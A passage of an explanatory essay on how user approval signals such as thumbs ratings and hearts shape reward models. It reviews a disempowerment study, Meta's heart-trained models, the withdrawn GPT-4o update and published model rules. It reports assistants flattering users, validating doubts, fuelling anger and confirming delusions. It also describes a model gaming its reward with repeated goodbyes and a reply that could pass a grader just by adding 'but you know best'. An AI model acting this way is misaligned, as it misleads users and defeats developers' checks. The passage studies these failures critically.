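Part of the pattern comes from how the researchers identified cases, though. They often identified harmful actions and value judgements by the user's regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs up. They identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people make when they are pleased. Someone who acted against their values without noticing wouldn't appear in the table's last row. The table is therefore weak evidence about how often people notice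 each kind of harm, but it shows that approval can stay high after an assistant has misled someone.

Hindsight feedback would catch many of the regretted messages, but it would miss any false belief that the user still held.

The higher approval for risky conversations may have other explanations. Users rated whole conversations, and only when they chose to. People who ask about personal troubles may rate more generously than people who ask about broken code. Sharma and colleagues found consistent patterns across topics, which counts against that explanation. But even among people discussing a break-up, those who want agreement may be easier to please than those who want an argument. The randomised trials of sycophantic advice avoid this problem and also found higher ratings for the assistant that took the user's side.

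Interactions with moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated data over the year, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around that time, but the rise was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. One possible explanation is that as models make fewer basic errors, people complain about them less, so personal conversations make up a larger share of what people rate.

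### Giving a reward model the choice

Developers combine many sources of feedback, so a reward model trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not reproduce those ratings. The researchers therefore tested a reward model directly. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended by inviting a disempowering reply, for instance with the user voicing a suspicion the assistant could confirm or pleading for someone else to decide. A smaller Claude model, told to be as validating and decisive as possible, wrote ten replies to each. The researchers kept the 360 prompts that produced disempowering replies most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of these without the special instructions, Opus graded them, and the reward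 model was used to select the highest-scoring replies by best-of-N sampling.

Suppose half of the replies to a prompt are disempowering, and a reward model selects the highest-scoring of four sampled replies. If it always scored disempowering replies lower, it would select one only when all four were disempowering, or 6% of the time. If it always scored them higher, it would select one 94% of the time, and if its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, 50% of the time. The real reward model behaved much like this last case. Even with 32 samples, it did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies.

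If the reward model had only reproduced users' thumbs ratings, we would expect the rate to rise. Its training in honesty and harmlessness may have partly offset its tendency to favour agreement. The two results also measure different things, since the thumbs ratings come from different people's conversations, while the reward model compared replies to the same request. A flat average can also hide errors in both directions if the reward model favours disempowering replies to some prompts and avoids them in others.

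The researchers published several pairs of replies in which the model scored the disempowering one higher. In one pair, the user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by early afternoon, and begs the assistant to decide what to do. A reply that orders the user to stop and eat scored 0.84. A reply that gives the same advice, but adds that the user knows their own body best and ends with a question, scored −0.14. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose the first reply 73% of the time.

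The first reply isn't obviously worse for this user, who needed lunch and asked for a decision about something minor. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that don't fit one's values. Some replies that fail their test may therefore serve the user well under the welfare standard.

The researchers also warn that the grader was noisy. It sometimes gave similar replies different grades for no apparent reason, and sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". They conclude that the true effect may be smaller than measured. Random grading errors could also make a reward model with a moderate preference look neutral. And because the researchers invented the prompts and kept the most provocative ones, the test can't show how the reward model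 handles ordinary requests.

### Training on hearts

Meta built a reward model from its users' approval alone. Meta AI users can add a heart to a chatbot reply they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. Only about 1 in 1,000 does, so they raised the share to 1 in 10 in their set of a million examples. Each example was a single reply, with or without a heart, rather than a pair of replies.

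One reason for choosing hearts was that people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This links hearts to engagement, which can rise while users' benefit falls, as in the potato chip model.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the pairwise accuracies on Chatbot Arena, because the two replies usually came from different conversations, which can make them easy to tell apart (for example, a warm farewell and an answer about tax). A more demanding test used ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tried on users. The reward model's average score for each version correlated at 0.95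 with the change in hearts. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.99, which is still high.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), and only the weight on predicted hearts differed. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts:

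| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | About 1,000 | About 1,100 | About 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the version trained with a smaller weight on hearts and by 28% in the version with a larger weight, with the biggest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The tone became more cheerful, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Han and colleagues report visible gaming of the reward only in that version, though in one of their examples the milder version answers a greeting with a farewell.

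The goodbyes arose because users tend to leave a heart when a conversation has gone well and is ending. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this pattern correctly, but that doesn't mean people would choose a farewell over an answer if they saw both. A reward model can therefore predict reactions accurately and still fail the choice standard once a developer trains an assistant on its predictions.

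Han and colleagues tested whether single replies can replace pairs. They randomly kept one reply from each pair in a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, and accuracy at ranking pairs fell by only about 3%. But in that data, good and bad replies are equally likely at every point in a conversation, so the test doesn't cover the timing problem that produced the goodbyes.

The reward model was also poor at telling accurate replies from inaccurate ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals. The drop in helpfulness is harder to interpret, because the helpfulness score came from another reward model, which Meta had fitted to annotators' comparisons. The drop shows that users' heart reactions and annotators' choices favored different replies, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone was better or worse off.

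### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had run into a similar problem on a much larger scale. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

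OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

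OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a made-up example shows how changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose the main signal scores the honest reply B one point above the flattering reply A. Adding the thumbs signal, which after weighting scores A 0.8 points above B, leaves B ahead by 0.2. Now suppose another change cuts the main signal's gap to 0.7. B would still win if this were the only change, but with both changes, A wins by 0.1.

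OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward signal used much the same kinds of evidence, so a model trained to win approval was likely to do well in the trial. The trial could detect whether the training had failed to please people, but not whether pleasing them was a mistake.

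In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who also worked on the values-card interviews, went further in comments collected in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling any use of thumbs data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

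The incident doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Meta's experiment is better evidence on that point because its three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. By its own account, OpenAI also had several other reward signals, expert testers and a trial with real users, and still released a model it had to withdraw.

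Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users reacted well. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them. The first two changes would give the company evidence that doesn't depend on approval, if the new tests don't rely on people's first impressions.

### Rules that developers publish

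Some developers publish the principles they use in training. OpenAI publishes its principles in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. The new version sets out five core values, which ask models to be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness is the foundation, and supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

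*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages that reject the two simplest policies. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate, when they most need its abilities, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant facts, overlooked consequences or more time to think, and it may raise these points. It shouldn't treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

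The Spec's example is an angry email that someone might later regret sending, much like the messages that Claude's users regretted. An assistant that follows the Spec could warn the person about this before they send the email. A thumbs up for the draft would come before any regret, too early to teach a reward model to favor such warnings.

In effect, the Spec bases what the assistant tells people on their informed preferences, and what it does on their actual choices. For the business plan, this favours reply B, because the owner would want to know the facts it contains. If the owner reads B and still asks for help with the lease, the assistant should help rather than keep arguing. Explicit instructions still count for a lot, because most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

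Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The owner who promised a dying parent to reopen the shop would be one. It is easy to say that the assistant should mention the likely losses, but much harder to say how often, or whether it should stay quiet once the owner has clearly made up their mind.

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 that relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles of action. Under the constitution, Claude should consider a person's deeper goals and long-term well-being along with the immediate request, avoid encouraging reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection, and respect people's right to make their own decisions. The constitution gives welfare a more explicit place than the Spec does,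 but in the business-plan case both documents would probably lead an assistant to be honest about the costs and leave the decision to the owner.

### Whether training meets the rules

OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, and Constantin reports that the company is testing new training methods to teach the five values. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of whether models follow their own developers' published rules, found that significant gaps remained and gives the GPT-4o update as an example. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released that update, so a written rule wasn't enough to prevent it.

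The best evidence about Claude comes from Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment. Anthropic had trained its reward model to favour honest and harmless replies, yet on the 360 prompts it did little to discourage disempowering ones. In real conversations, Claude sometimes confirmed delusions that its developers would certainly have wanted it to question. But the Claude models in the study came out before the January 2026 constitution, so the study couldn't test whether training on that document has helped. Sharma and colleagues recommend making empowerment an explicit target of reward models, and studying how to train on users' long-term outcomes instead of their immediate satisfaction.

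A reward model for empowerment would need to recognise it reliably. The study's grader sometimes passed advice that it would otherwise have marked as disempowering, because the reply added "but you know best". An assistant trained against such a grader could learn to add the phrase and change nothing else. For example, if reply A praised the business plan and then told the owner that the decision was theirs, it would still leave the owner's mistake about the market uncorrected.
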